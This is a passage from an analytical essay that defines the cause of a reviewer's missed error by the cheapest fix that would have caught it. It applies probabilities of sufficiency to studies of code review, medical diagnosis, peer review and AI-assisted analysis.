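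### Fixes that would make the definition useless

The allowed fixes must exclude a note that points out the MD5 line. If such notes were allowed, a missing note would be the cause of every miss. Such a note is rather like the placebo example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because a reviewer who has the note can report the error without reading the code.

The definition must therefore exclude any fix that uses information available only once someone had discovered the error. A simple test is whether the team could have applied the same fix to every change it reviewed that month, including the correct ones. A list of unsafe functions passes because the team could have sent it out with every change, while a note about line 212 fails because it would have been false for nearly all of them.

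Medical researchers have a similar rule. *Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Singh and colleagues, 2015) treats a diagnostic error as a missed opportunity, meaning that somebody could have done something different to reach the right diagnosis sooner. The evidence for this must have existed at the time of the supposed error. *Beyond Individual Fault*, a framework for judging medical liability in obstetrics, likewise separates what turned out to be present from what staff could reasonably have detected at the time.

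Hindsight can still affect which candidate fixes people consider. "Check how this change stores secrets" passes the test, since a team could attach it to every change, but an investigator would probably think of it only because the missed error involved a password. Before the miss, the team would have had no reason to prefer it to forty other sensible instructions. A fair version of the fix would include all of these instructions, which would take longer to read and leave less attention for each. So the investigator should assess the effort the whole list requires and its chance of catching the error, or choose the candidate fixes before looking at the miss.

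Hindsight probably also inflates estimates of the chance of catching the error. According to *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, reviewers who know the outcome of a case overestimate how probable the correct diagnosis was at the time. An investigator who already knows about the MD5 line will presumably likewise overestimate the chance that ten more minutes would have exposed it.

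Answers can also leak into repairs when researchers try to keep them out. CausalFlow's repair prompt contains the correct answer to the task, along with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of proposed repairs that worked on the hard web-search questions fell from 62.6% to 41.4%, so about a third of the successes may have depended on it. That comparison covered only 21 runs. The share fell by six percentage points on medical browsing, barely changed on arithmetic, and rose by six points on programming. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that this is because programming tasks come with tests that already limit what counts as a repair, while web searches have nothing similar. Much of the work that human overseers find hard to judge also lacks such tests.

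*Robust Root Cause Diagnosis Using In-Distribution Interventions* (Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) instead allows only fixes that return a component to a value it usually takes. The method is designed to find the source of faults in cloud computing systems, and it also requires that the component behaved abnormally while the components feeding into it behaved normally. Applied to reviews, it would let an investigator restore the usual half hour to a reviewer who had only ten minutes, but not grant them a month. This rules out absurd fixes, but it would also rule out giving the team a scanner it had never owned. Nor could rushing count as a cause if the team always rushes its reviews, because rushing would then be normal.

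The other trivial fix is to have the evaluator reject everything, which takes no effort and never misses an error. Requiring the evaluator to report the particular error doesn't prevent this, because a reviewer could write "this may be unsafe" beside all three hundred lines. Milder versions are more tempting in practice, such as telling reviewers to be stricter, which will produce more catches even if nobody gets better at telling good code from bad.

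A cap on false alarms deals with this. Let *f*(*a*) be the share of correct work that the evaluator reports as wrong under fix *a*, and let *F* be the highest share the team will accept. The full definition is then

*a*′ = arg min { *c*(*a*) : *a* ∈ *A*, PS(*a*) ≥ *t*, *f*(*a*) ≤ *F* },

where *A* contains only fixes that pass the test about hindsight.

The cap, like the threshold, can change the cause. The scanner in the table produces nine false alarms per hundred correct changes, because programmers also use MD5 for harmless jobs such as checking whether a file has changed. If the team accepts up to ten, the scanner remains an eligible fix. If it accepts only six, then at *t* = 0.8 the cause of the miss becomes the lack of a security specialist, who costs fifteen times as much as the scanner. Investigators should set both numbers before they look at the case, so that they can't adjust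 them to get the cause they want.

### When several fixes would have worked, or only a combination

Often, several of the listed fixes would each have been sufficient. The definition uses the one that requires the fewest resources. If two fixes tie, the miss has two causes, which is harmless because either fix would work.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that several different interventions could each repair the same failed run of an AI agent, and they concluded that blaming a single step is often ill-posed. They re-examined 29 cases from Who&When, a benchmark in which human annotators had marked the one step whose correction would have led to success, and thought the annotators' choice was uncertain in 14. Nine of those 14 runs contained several separate attempts at the task, each of which could have its own fatal mistake. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on 53% of the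 clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of its apparent errors were probably other valid answers.

Other systems decide by rule. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, choose the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (2026) compares how directly each candidate explains the failure. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anomalies to Failures*, rate each error's repair value as high, medium or low, depending on whether fixing it alone would prevent the failure or make it much less serious.

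Even when investigators are correct about what would have happened, these rules can lead them to different causes. Choosing the earliest step makes sense for someone who wants to stop errors from spreading through a run. A team that is about to pay for a fix may prefer the cheapest one, as long as the investigator also lists the other fixes that qualified.

The definition's menu of fixes should include combinations as well as single fixes. Suppose a reviewer would have caught the error only with both the list of unsafe functions and ten more minutes to use it. Neither fix works alone, so a menu of single fixes would wrongly give no cause. Seven fixes make 127 possible sets, but an investigator can ignore any set that requires more resources than a fix already known to work.

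In this case the lack of a list and the lack of time were each enough to produce the miss. Supplying only the list or only the time would have changed nothing, so neither absence passes the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) uses the word "overdetermination" for a recognised cause that fails this test. A common example is a forest fire that a lightning strike and an arsonist's match could each have started. An influential definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl counts both the lightning and the match as causes, as *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains.

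*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) changed that definition so that the lightning and the match together form one cause, and each is part of it. This version fits missed errors better, because a team that buys only the list or only the ten minutes has wasted its money. Halpern also requires a cause to contain nothing unnecessary, since otherwise "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" could be the cause of a fire. If every fix costs something, a cheapest set meets this requirement, because removing an unnecessary fix would save money.

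Nagalapatti and colleagues had to deal with idle members because any larger set that includes the true causes also appears to repair the fault. They divide the credit using Shapley values, which average how much each member adds to all possible combinations of the others. The list and the ten minutes would each get half the credit. That split doesn't help the team decide what to buy, even though it seems fair, because the team needs both.

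Combinations also matter when no single fix is certain to work. In the table, the instruction fails 45% of the time and the list fails 40% of the time. If these failures were independent, both would fail in 0.45 × 0.40 = 18% of cases. The pair would then have a catch chance of 0.82 at a cost of four dollars, and would replace the eight-dollar scanner as the cheapest fix at *t* = 0.8. But a tired reviewer who ignores the instruction will probably ignore the list too. If the pair's true chance is nearer 0.65, it falls below *t* and the scanner is still the cheapest fix.

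### When nothing on the menu would have worked

If no fix or set of fixes qualifies, the definition returns no cause. This is best recorded as "no cause on this menu", because the result may mean only that the menu was short or that nobody tried the fixes properly. CausalFlow found no working repair for 744 of its 1,299 failed runs, or 57%, after trying three versions of each step. Its success rate was lowest on the hard web-search questions, at 21.9%, and Bonagiri and colleagues think many of those runs failed because the agent never retrieved the information it needed. A small change to one step cannot supply that information. Ma and colleagues turned only 18% to 28% of failures into successes on their two main sets of tasks, and they deliberately changed the instructions agents received rather than giving them new abilities.

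Misses for which no fix is found need their own line in any tally of causes. Suppose a team studies 100 misses, traces 40 to missing checklists and three to missing tools, and finds nothing that would have fixed the other 57. If it reports only the 43 misses that have a cause, missing checklists will seem to account for 93% of its misses rather than 40%.

The empty result is most awkward for AI work that is beyond any available evaluator. Suppose an AI system writes a long argument that its successor is safe to deploy, and the argument contains a subtle error. No reviewer can follow the argument, more time doesn't help, and nobody has written the reference material. The definition would find no cause on the menu for any such miss, although these may be the errors that researchers in scalable oversight most want to understand. The team often wouldn't know it had missed anything unless experimenters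 had planted the error or it later caused damage.

The definition must exclude ideal fixes, such as a reviewer clever enough to follow the argument. Woodward's account seems to allow them, as it allows the moon to count as a cause of the tides even though we can't move it. But we can use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would change if the moon moved, and we have no comparable theory of what a much cleverer reviewer would notice. If "clever enough" just means "able to find this error", the fix works by definition and we learn nothing from it. We also can't rank it against other fixes, because we can't say how much money or effort it would take.

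More specific ideal fixes can be worth considering. A team might have good reason to think that an unbuilt proof checker for some branch of mathematics would have exposed the error. It might also give a reviewer the correct answer to one step of a long argument and find that the reviewer can then judge the rest. That breaks the rule about hindsight, so it can't count as a fix, but it shows which step kept the reviewer from judging the argument. These results belong on a separate list of things to build. If the team put the proof checker on the ordinary menu at an invented price, it would have a cause for the miss but still no way to catch the next one.

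## Estimating whether a fix would have caught the error

Nobody can observe whether a fix would have led the reviewer to catch the MD5 error, because the review with that fix never took place.

Courts face the same difficulty. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in two particular women. The court was willing to consider the general claim only for the highest dose, and found the claim about the two women unproven. A clinical trial can support the general claim by comparing how often people develop diabetes with and without the drug, but it can't settle the claim about particular women, because some people who took the drug would have developed diabetes anyway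 and nobody can tell which.

The average effect of a fix supports a general claim, but the definition concerns a particular miss. If an instruction raises the share of reviewers who catch an error from 21% to 61%, a manager has good reason to issue it but still doesn't know whether it would have prevented any given miss.

### The probability of sufficiency and its bounds

Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* formally defines the probability that one event was a necessary or a sufficient cause of another. For an error that a reviewer caught with a fix in place, the probability of necessity is the chance that they would have missed it without the fix. A manager could use this to defend last year's spending on a scanner. Someone investigating a miss needs the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that the fix would have led the reviewer to catch the error. The definition of a miss's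 cause by its fix uses this second probability.

Restricting the question to misses makes a difference. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) imagine a Mr B, who has survived a disease without taking a certain drug and is thinking of starting it. In their invented figures, 0.2% of patients who chose the drug died, as did 1.6% of patients who received it in a randomised trial. Because Mr B survived without the drug, he may differ from both groups, and the figures only narrow his risk to between 0.2% and 3.1%. Similarly, a reviewer who has missed an error is probably worse at spotting it than the average reviewer, so the catch rate among everyone who had the fix may overstate that reviewer's chance of catching it with the fix.

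Suppose experimenters randomly give a fix to some reviewers and not to others. Let *p*₀ be the share who catch the error without the fix, and *p*₁ the share who catch it with the fix. Each reviewer belongs in one cell of this table, where the letters are shares of all reviewers.

| | Would catch it with the fix | Would miss it with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Would catch it without the fix | *b* | *d* |
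| Would miss it without the fix | *h* | *n* |

The experiment shows that *b* + *d* = *p*₀ and *b* + *h* = *p*₁, but nobody can say which cell a given reviewer belongs in. The probability of sufficiency is the helped share *h* divided by everyone who would miss the error unaided, which is 1 − *p*₀. Subtracting one equation from the other gives *h* = *p*₁ − *p*₀ + *d*, so

PS = (*p*₁ − *p*₀ + *d*) / (1 − *p*₀).

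The only unknown is *d*, the share of reviewers whom the fix would cause to miss an error they would otherwise have caught. It can't be less than zero, and it can't be more than *p*₀, because only people who would catch the error unaided have a catch to lose. PS must also lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

max(0, (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)) ≤ PS ≤ min(1, *p*₁ / (1 − *p*₀)).

Tian and Pearl showed that tightening these bounds requires further assumptions. One is monotonicity, which here means that the fix never turns a catch into a miss. If so, *d* = 0 and the lower bound is the exact answer. As Dawid and Musio point out about a similar assumption, data generally can't confirm it, because nobody sees the same person both with and without the treatment on the same occasion.

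### What happened when reviewers were told to think about security

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports a suitable experiment with 150 developers. Each reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which registered new users for a web service. The researchers had planted two flaws. The code hashed passwords with MD5, and after a database error it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file.

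Braz and colleagues gave one group no special instructions. A second group read a definition of a software vulnerability and learned that the researchers were interested in security issues. Two more groups received the same instructions and a checklist, with 22 items for one group and seven for the other.

| Group | Reviewers | Caught the MD5 flaw | Caught the logging flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33 | 7 (21%) | 1 (3%) |
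| Security instruction | 41 | 25 (61%) | 19 (46%) |
| Instruction and long checklist | 35 | 20 (57%) | 16 (46%) |
| Instruction and short checklist | 41 | 28 (68%) | 19 (46%) |

For the MD5 flaw, the lower bound on the instruction's probability of sufficiency is (0.61 − 0.21) / 0.79, or about 50.6%, and the upper bound is 0.61 / 0.79, or about 77%. For the logging flaw, the bounds are about 45% and 48%. An investigator who used the lower bound and a threshold of 50% would accept the instruction as a sufficient fix for the MD5 flaw but not for the logging flaw.

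The logging range is much narrower because only one uninstructed reviewer caught that flaw, so the instruction could have caused very few reviewers to miss it. When the fix raises the catch rate and the upper bound is below 1, as in these cases, the gap between the bounds is *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀). This is convenient for scalable oversight, because an experiment gives the tightest bounds for errors that almost nobody catches unaided.

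The answer's position in the 50% to 77% range depends on how often the instruction backfires. At 77%, every reviewer who would have caught the MD5 flaw unaided would miss it once told to think about security, which is absurd. But monotonicity is probably not quite true either. Reviewers are somewhat unpredictable, and someone may catch an error one day that they would have missed on another. A few instructed reviewers will therefore miss, by chance, an error they would have caught without the instruction.

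In the extreme case, where all reviewers are equally able and luck alone decides each review, we would learn nothing about a reviewer from their miss. The probability of sufficiency would then be *p*₁, or 61% for the MD5 flaw. Dawid and Musio describe a model that allows for this, with chance operating separately in the real event and the imagined one. Real reviewers differ, and those who would catch the flaw unaided are presumably also more likely to catch it when instructed. If so, the probability of sufficiency is at most *p*₁, which leaves about 50% to 61% for the MD5 flaw and 45% to 46% for the logging flaw.

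### From the average miss to a particular one

These figures apply when all we know about a reviewer is that they missed the flaw. Knowing more can change the answer a lot. Suppose half of the reviewers have had security training, and the instruction raises the catch rate for the MD5 flaw from 42% to 92% among trained reviewers and from 0% to 30% among untrained ones. The overall catch rates are still 21% without the instruction and 61% with it, but the bounds on the overall probability of sufficiency narrow to about 51% and 56%. The probability is at least 86% for a trained reviewer who missed the flaw and exactly 30% for an untrained one. At a threshold of 0.5, the missing instruction could therefore be the cause of the trained reviewer's miss but not of the untrained reviewer's.

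*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) argues more generally that even incomplete knowledge of how causes are connected can tighten the bounds. But Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, found that even ideal evidence about the steps between a cause and its effect may narrow the bounds only modestly. An experimenter might gather such evidence about the steps between the fix and the verdict by tracking reviewers' eyes to see whether the instruction gets them to look at the MD5 line.

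The catch rates are also uncertain because the comparison involves only 74 people. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) derive margins of error for such bounds in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*. Their method gives 95% confidence intervals for the MD5 counts of 30% to 71% for the lower bound and 54% to 100% for the upper bound. For the logging flaw, the intervals are 29% to 61% and 32% to 64%, though the approximation behind them is poor when only one person in a group caught the error. The instruction passed the threshold by half a percentage point, which is too little to be meaningful given these margins. Cutting the margin on the MD5 lower bound from 21 points to five would take nearly 1,300 reviewers.

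Some problems would remain even with a larger sample. Of the 522 people who opened the study, 357 didn't finish it, and Braz and colleagues excluded another 15 who hadn't taken part properly. If the security instruction made people who felt unsure about security quit, the instructed reviewers who stayed would have been better than average, and the instruction would look more effective than it was. The experiment also can't show how often instructed reviewers would object to a sound change, because everyone reviewed the same flawed one.

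### Odds ratios and checklists

Braz and colleagues report that instructed developers were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. This figure is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. Odds are catches divided by misses. Across both flaws, the three instructed groups made 127 catches and 107 misses, while the uninstructed group made 8 catches and 58 misses. The odds of a catch were between eight and nine times as high with the instruction, but the chance of a catch was about four and a half times as high (54% compared with 12%). Neither ratio measures the share of misses that the instruction would have prevented.

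Adding a checklist to the instruction made no significant difference, even though the researchers had tailored the short checklist to this change and its flaws. Such tailoring would break the rule against fixes that rely on hindsight, and a checklist written without hindsight would presumably do no better. But with groups of about forty, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that checklists are useless. Among reviewers who missed the MD5 flaw despite the instruction, the short checklist's probability of sufficiency is between 19% and 100%.

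With the instruction alone, 19 of 41 reviewers caught the logging flaw, and 19 of 41 caught it with the short checklist. The average effect is zero, yet the bounds on the probability of sufficiency run from 0% to 86%. At 86%, the checklist would lead 19 of the 22 reviewers who had missed the flaw to catch it, and all 19 who had caught it to miss it. That is implausible, but it shows a gap in the definition. A fix can have a high probability of sufficiency without raising the overall catch rate, because the probability ignores reviewers whom the fix causes to miss the flaw. Before calling the absence of a fix the cause of a miss, an investigator should also check that the fix raises the overall catch rate.

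### What the reviewers blamed

After the review, Braz and colleagues showed participants both flaws and asked why they had missed them. The 26 uninstructed reviewers who missed the MD5 flaw most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience (ten mentions). They also cited attention to other aspects of the code (five) and wrong assumptions about it (four). Yet the instruction, which gave no information about MD5, would probably have led about half of these reviewers to catch the flaw.

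The two findings can both be true. The instruction would have prevented half of the 26 misses, and all ten mentions of missing knowledge could come from the other 13. It would then have helped nobody who lacked the knowledge and about four in five of the others. On this reading, the 50% probability of sufficiency is an average over two different groups, and it would be a mistake to tell someone who had never heard that MD5 was unsafe that they missed the error because nobody mentioned security.

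But some people who said they lacked the knowledge might still have caught the flaw with the instruction. If the instruction had no effect on them, random assignment should have produced similar shares of such people in both groups. The 33 uninstructed reviewers mentioned lacking knowledge ten times, and the 41 instructed ones seven times. That difference could easily be chance, and a mention is not quite the same as a person, but it could also plausibly arise because reviewers prompted to think about security can look up what they don't know. One participant who had a checklist, for example, reported searching Google during the review to find out how strong MD5 was.

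The self-reports also have a weakness. Participants gave their reasons after reading why MD5 is unsafe, and someone who has just had a point explained can easily mistake "I didn't think of this" for "I didn't know this." Some answers are more convincing because they describe a judgement made at the time. One reviewer, who missed the flaw even with a checklist, had considered MD5 and "estimated during the review that it was a good choice." An instruction to think about security would do little for a reviewer who has already done so and reached the wrong answer.

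For the logging flaw, which takes less specialist knowledge to recognise, uninstructed reviewers mostly said that they had been concentrating on something else (nine mentions) or had overlooked the code (six). Only four mentions concerned knowledge. If self-reports were reliable, the instruction should have prevented a larger share of the logging misses than of the MD5 misses. The lower bound on that share is slightly smaller for the logging flaw, but the margins of error are far too wide to conclude much from the difference.

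### Asking the same reviewer to look again

An investigator could avoid the bounds by studying only people who have already missed the error. Tian and Pearl recommend this approach for Mr B. Researchers could measure his risk by giving the drug to a random sample of people who had not been taking it. Tian and Pearl add that this reasoning works only if the person stays the same between the two occasions. That assumption may be reasonable for a patient's susceptibility to a drug, but a reviewer who looks at the same code again has changed, at least by having read it once.

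Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 developers to review a change to a system for managing employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the code was open to SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which a program pastes user input into a database query, so an attacker can type in commands. The other 66 saw a less familiar flaw, in which the program accepted a number without checking its limits and a user could gain by entering a negative one.

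After the first review, the researchers told participants that the study was about security, explained what a vulnerability is, and asked about their knowledge and habits. They then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had not found it to look again.

| Flaw | Caught on first look | Caught after the warning, among those who had missed it |
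|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |

(The percentages here follow from the paper's tables. Its text gives 18% for the first-look catches of the unchecked number, which doesn't match the count of 14 out of 66.)

Braz and colleagues conclude that the warning helped people to detect both flaws. They rely on McNemar's test, which compares how many people switched from a miss to a catch with how many switched the other way. But people who had already found the flaw had no reason to review the code again, so nobody had a real chance to switch from a catch to a miss. The number of catches would have gone up even if the researchers had only asked people to look again.

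We don't know how much a second look alone would have raised the catch rate, because no group took one without a warning. For both flaws, the catch rate was lower on the warned second look than on the unwarned first look. If luck alone decided who caught the SQL injection, about 65% of those who missed it should have caught it on a second look without a warning, compared with the 46% who caught it with one. Skill surely mattered too, and people who had missed the flaw once were probably less likely than average to catch it the next time. Even so, it isn't obvious that the warning worked better than plain rereading would have.

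However, the researchers had also planted an ordinary bug in the code, and none of the 70 participants who missed it on the first look reported it on the second. If rereading were a powerful fix, one would expect at least a few to have found it. But these participants were searching for a security flaw, so they may have overlooked the bug or not bothered to mention it.

Many participants who found the SQL injection after the warning said they had needed a reminder to focus on security. Others had already noticed the flaw but lacked the confidence to report it, an explanation given three times. The warning made this second group more willing to object but no better at finding errors, and reviewers who are more willing to object will probably also raise more false alarms.

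The warning also fails the test for fixes that rely on hindsight, because it would be false for most changes. The instruction in the 2022 experiment contained no claim about the code, so a team could use it every day.

### A design that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would combine random assignment with a second look. The experimenters would plant errors in some pieces of work and leave others correct, and every evaluator would first review a mixture of the two without help. Everyone would then review the whole mixture again, because asking them to recheck only the items they had got wrong would warn them that they had made mistakes.

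For the second look, the experimenters would randomly assign each evaluator to a group. One group would get nothing new, and each of the others would get one fix from the menu, which runs from the least effort to the most. Suppose that evaluators catch 20% of the original misses on an unaided second look and 50% with the instruction. Then for at least 30% of the misses, the instruction leads evaluators to catch an error that they would not catch by rereading alone. The experimenters would also check how often evaluators reject correct items. If evaluators reject 5% of them with the instruction and 4% without it, the gain is probably real. If they reject 30% with the instruction, it has mostly made them more likely to reject any item, correct or not.

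Testing every fix on a separate group takes a lot of people. A design that needs fewer would start each evaluator on the least expensive fix and move them to the next one whenever they missed the error again. This gives a cheapest sufficient fix for every miss, but by the time somebody reaches the scanner, they may have read the code five times. They will also have guessed that something is wrong with it, unless correct items go through the same sequence. To deal with the repetition, experimenters could start each person at a random point in the sequence and have a control group review the code the same number of times without help.

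The problem largely disappears when the evaluator is a language model. An experimenter can run the same model on the same item many times, with and without the fix, and earlier runs don't affect later ones. If the verdicts differ only because of random sampling, a miss in one run doesn't help predict the next verdict, so the probability of sufficiency for that item is the share of runs with the fix in which the model catches the error. The experimenter doesn't need bounds or second looks, but still needs correct items to measure false alarms.

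Whether the evaluators are people or models, the results apply to real work only if the seeded errors resemble the errors that evaluators miss in practice. This is hard to ensure because experimenters know only about the misses that someone later discovered.

### Tracing a miss further back

The probability of sufficiency considers each fix separately, but one cause often acts through another, as when a short deadline makes a reviewer skim. *Probability of Root Cause* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proves that existing measures are biased towards the later cause in such a chain. Under the paper's assumptions, if the deadline affects the miss only by making the reviewer skim, changing the deadline cannot score higher than preventing the skimming.

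They propose a different measure, the probability of root cause. A factor is a root cause of an outcome in a particular case if changing it would have changed the outcome and no other factor on the list affects the outcome through it. The measure is the probability that both conditions hold, given what is known about the case.

Their main example is a patient with high blood pressure and heart disease who does not exercise and has a poor diet. An existing measure gives heart disease a score of 0.72, far above lack of exercise (0.34) or poor diet (0.19). But the lack of exercise and poor diet may have caused the heart disease. The probability that heart disease is the root cause is only 0.24, compared with 0.54 for lack of exercise and poor diet combined. The remaining 0.22 is the probability that nothing on the list is the root cause.

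The same calculation works for reviews. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the reviewer would have caught the MD5 flaw if they had not skimmed, and that reviewers skim a third as often when they have plenty of time. Skimming then has a 23% chance of being the root cause (a third of 70%), the deadline has a 47% chance, and there is a 30% chance that neither is. The definition returns "no cause on this menu" only when every fix falls below the threshold, but an investigator could usefully report the chance that neither is the root cause even when some fix has passed.

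For the fixes themselves, the new measure often changes nothing. If experimenters hand out scanners at random, nothing else on the list affects who lacks one, so the probability that the lack of a scanner is the root cause of a miss is exactly the scanner's probability of sufficiency. The two measures differ only when the list includes conditions that influence each other, such as deadlines, tiredness and skimming. To get a single number in those cases, Lu and colleagues have to assume that no factor helps to prevent a later one and that no hidden factor affects several of them. They acknowledge that these assumptions are strong and generally can't be tested with data. The first might fail here, because a tight deadline could make some reviewers skim and others concentrate harder.

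## What experiments with time, training, tools and decomposition found

Few studies of reviewers assign a fix at random, use known errors and include correct work. But any study that reports catch rates with a fix (*p*₁) and without it (*p*₀) allows a rough check. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the fix would have prevented at least (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀) of the misses, which is the lower bound on the probability of sufficiency. An investigator with a threshold of 50% can then check which familiar explanations, such as rushing or poor training, meet it.

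### Time

*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) timed 117 internal medicine residents as each diagnosed eight written cases. Residents spent an average of 129 seconds on the cases they got wrong and 115 seconds on the cases they got right, although medical researchers often blame wrong diagnoses on fast thinking and recommend slowing down. The study compared each resident's own right and wrong answers, so the gap can't be due to quick residents being better doctors.

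The researchers first had residents assess six other cases, and randomised which potentially misleading diagnoses each resident met there to test whether residents would wrongly reuse them. They mostly didn't. After those six cases, everyone worked at their own pace, so time was not randomised.

Harder cases probably take longer and also produce more errors, as Staal and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose residents see equal numbers of easy and hard cases. They spend 105 seconds on each easy case and get six out of seven right, and spend 135 seconds on each hard case and get three out of seven right. The average time is then 115 seconds for right answers and 129 for wrong ones. These averages would be the same whether another minute would have corrected all of the wrong diagnoses or none of them. So the experiment doesn't show whether a lack of time caused these errors. To find out, someone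 would have to set the time limits at random.

The residents typically spent two minutes on their correct answers too. This undermines the common inference that a reviewer who spent only two minutes on a file rushed.

A team might instead let evaluators ask for more time or reference material. Residents wanted to look something up in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence was a better guide, at about 12 points higher (out of 100) for right answers than for wrong ones. But a resident's average confidence was almost unrelated to their overall accuracy, so a rule such as "ask for help below 60% confidence" would work very differently from one person to the next.

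### Training and expertise

Training is a natural response when an evaluator seems to have missed an error for lack of knowledge. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined randomised trials from medical journals up to June 2015. Five of the comparisons tested training or feedback for reviewers, which did not improve the quality of their reports. In the largest, Schroter and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 609 *BMJ* reviewers to receive training or not, and tested them on a fabricated manuscript containing errors.

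These trials are weaker evidence than they look. The pooled outcome was an editor's or researcher's rating of the whole report, including its tone and how well it supported its comments, so catching one more error could leave the rating almost unchanged. Many reviewers also dropped out. Schroter and colleagues' analysis included 418 of the 609, and another trial randomised 150 reviewers but analysed only 22. Bruce and colleagues rated four of the five comparisons as at high risk of bias for this reason. The trials give no catch rates from which to calculate a bound, so the most one can conclude is that training sounding helpful isn't enough reason to blame a referee's miss on a lack of it.

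Adding a different evaluator did better. In two trials, editors sent some manuscripts, chosen at random, to a statistician as well as the usual reviewers. The final versions of those manuscripts scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on a scale of how clearly a paper reports its research. If scores follow a bell curve, a manuscript seen by a statistician would score higher than one that wasn't about two times in three. This result also doesn't show what share of errors reviewers caught, but it is good evidence that the lack of a statistician can be a cause of bad papers.

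A general expert may help less than a specialist with one job. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026; not the team behind DoVer) observed 20 professionals at a large technology company. They classed eight as data science experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' self-reported experience and confidence. Expertise can't be assigned at random, so the experts may have differed from the novices in other ways.

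Each participant had 30 minutes to work with an AI agent to build a model that would predict which employees were about to leave. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to invent a stand-in, for example by marking people who worked long evenings as likely leavers. If evening hours are also an input, the model merely learns that rule, and its accuracy looks very high. The agent made this kind of mistake by default.

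Fifteen participants finished with a trained model. Eleven of those models had the flaw, and none of the 11 participants noticed it. They were four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices. If the two groups were otherwise alike, expertise would have prevented between 14% and 43% of the novices' failures. Two participants had the AI check its own work, one by having agents critique each other and the other by asking whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both submitted complete notebooks that still had the flaw.

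Participants then worked without AI on another analysis, about who was using an AI assistant at work. They edited a plan, then criticised a notebook. Ma and colleagues had planted eight defects in these documents, five of them in both. The last column here is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Defect | Caught in the plan | Caught in the notebook | Caught in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out people who never used the assistant | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 |
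| Measures use in only one way | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Compares departments but not job levels | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Treats a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Uses an unsuitable bar chart | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Participants caught 39 of a possible 100 defects in the plan, but only 16 of those 39 again in the notebook. In the other 23 cases, a person didn't report a defect they had just shown they could recognise. Some may have thought it pointless to repeat themselves, but probably not all. Participants also caught 12 of the 61 defects they had missed in the plan, about a fifth, when they appeared in the notebook, although nobody had supplied a fix. If an investigator gave a reviewer a checklist and a second document, and the same proportion of misses disappeared, the investigator would have no reason to credit the checklist.

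The other three defects appeared only in the notebook, and finding them required comparing its claims with its code or results. Three people noticed a chart whose scale made tiny differences look large. Nobody noticed that the code didn't do what the text said, or that the write-up never mentioned that the analysis had found no relationship. Since none of the eight experts caught these two defects, replacing a novice with a similar expert doesn't look like a sufficient fix. With so few experts, their true catch rate could be as high as 31%, which is still well below a threshold of 50%.

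### Checklists

Bruce and colleagues combined two trials of reporting checklists and found no improvement in the final manuscripts. The tailored security checklist likewise added no measurable benefit for the code reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study.

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 90 medical students in Berlin into groups and had each student diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. One group only gave a diagnosis. Another had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. The rest did the same with a list of 17 possible causes of breathlessness, which included the right diagnosis for only three of the six patients. The researchers warned these students that the list might not include the right diagnosis.

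| Condition | Correct final diagnosis | Right diagnosis on the student's own list | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49% | – | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to list alternatives | 53% | 69% | 3 min 28 s |
| Checklist that included the right diagnosis | 75% | 89% | 3 min 52 s |
| Checklist that left it out | 43% | 66% | 4 min 20 s |

The prompt would have prevented at least 8% of the errors made without help, an effect small enough to be due to chance. The checklist that included the right diagnosis would have prevented at least 51%, or 45% after Kämmer and colleagues adjusted for case difficulty. On the unadjusted figure, the absence of that checklist could narrowly count as the cause of a wrong diagnosis.

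But a hospital can't give checklists only to doctors whose patients have a condition on the list. "A list that contains the answer" therefore fails the rule against hindsight, much like a note about the MD5 line. The hospital can only choose a list that contains the answer some of the time. In this experiment that was half the time, which gives an average accuracy of 59% and a lower bound of only 20%. On the raw figures, the list would have to include the right diagnosis for 98% of patients for the bound to reach 50%. It would have to include it for 19% just to match students' accuracy without a list, because they did slightly worse with a list that left it out (though that drop could be chance).

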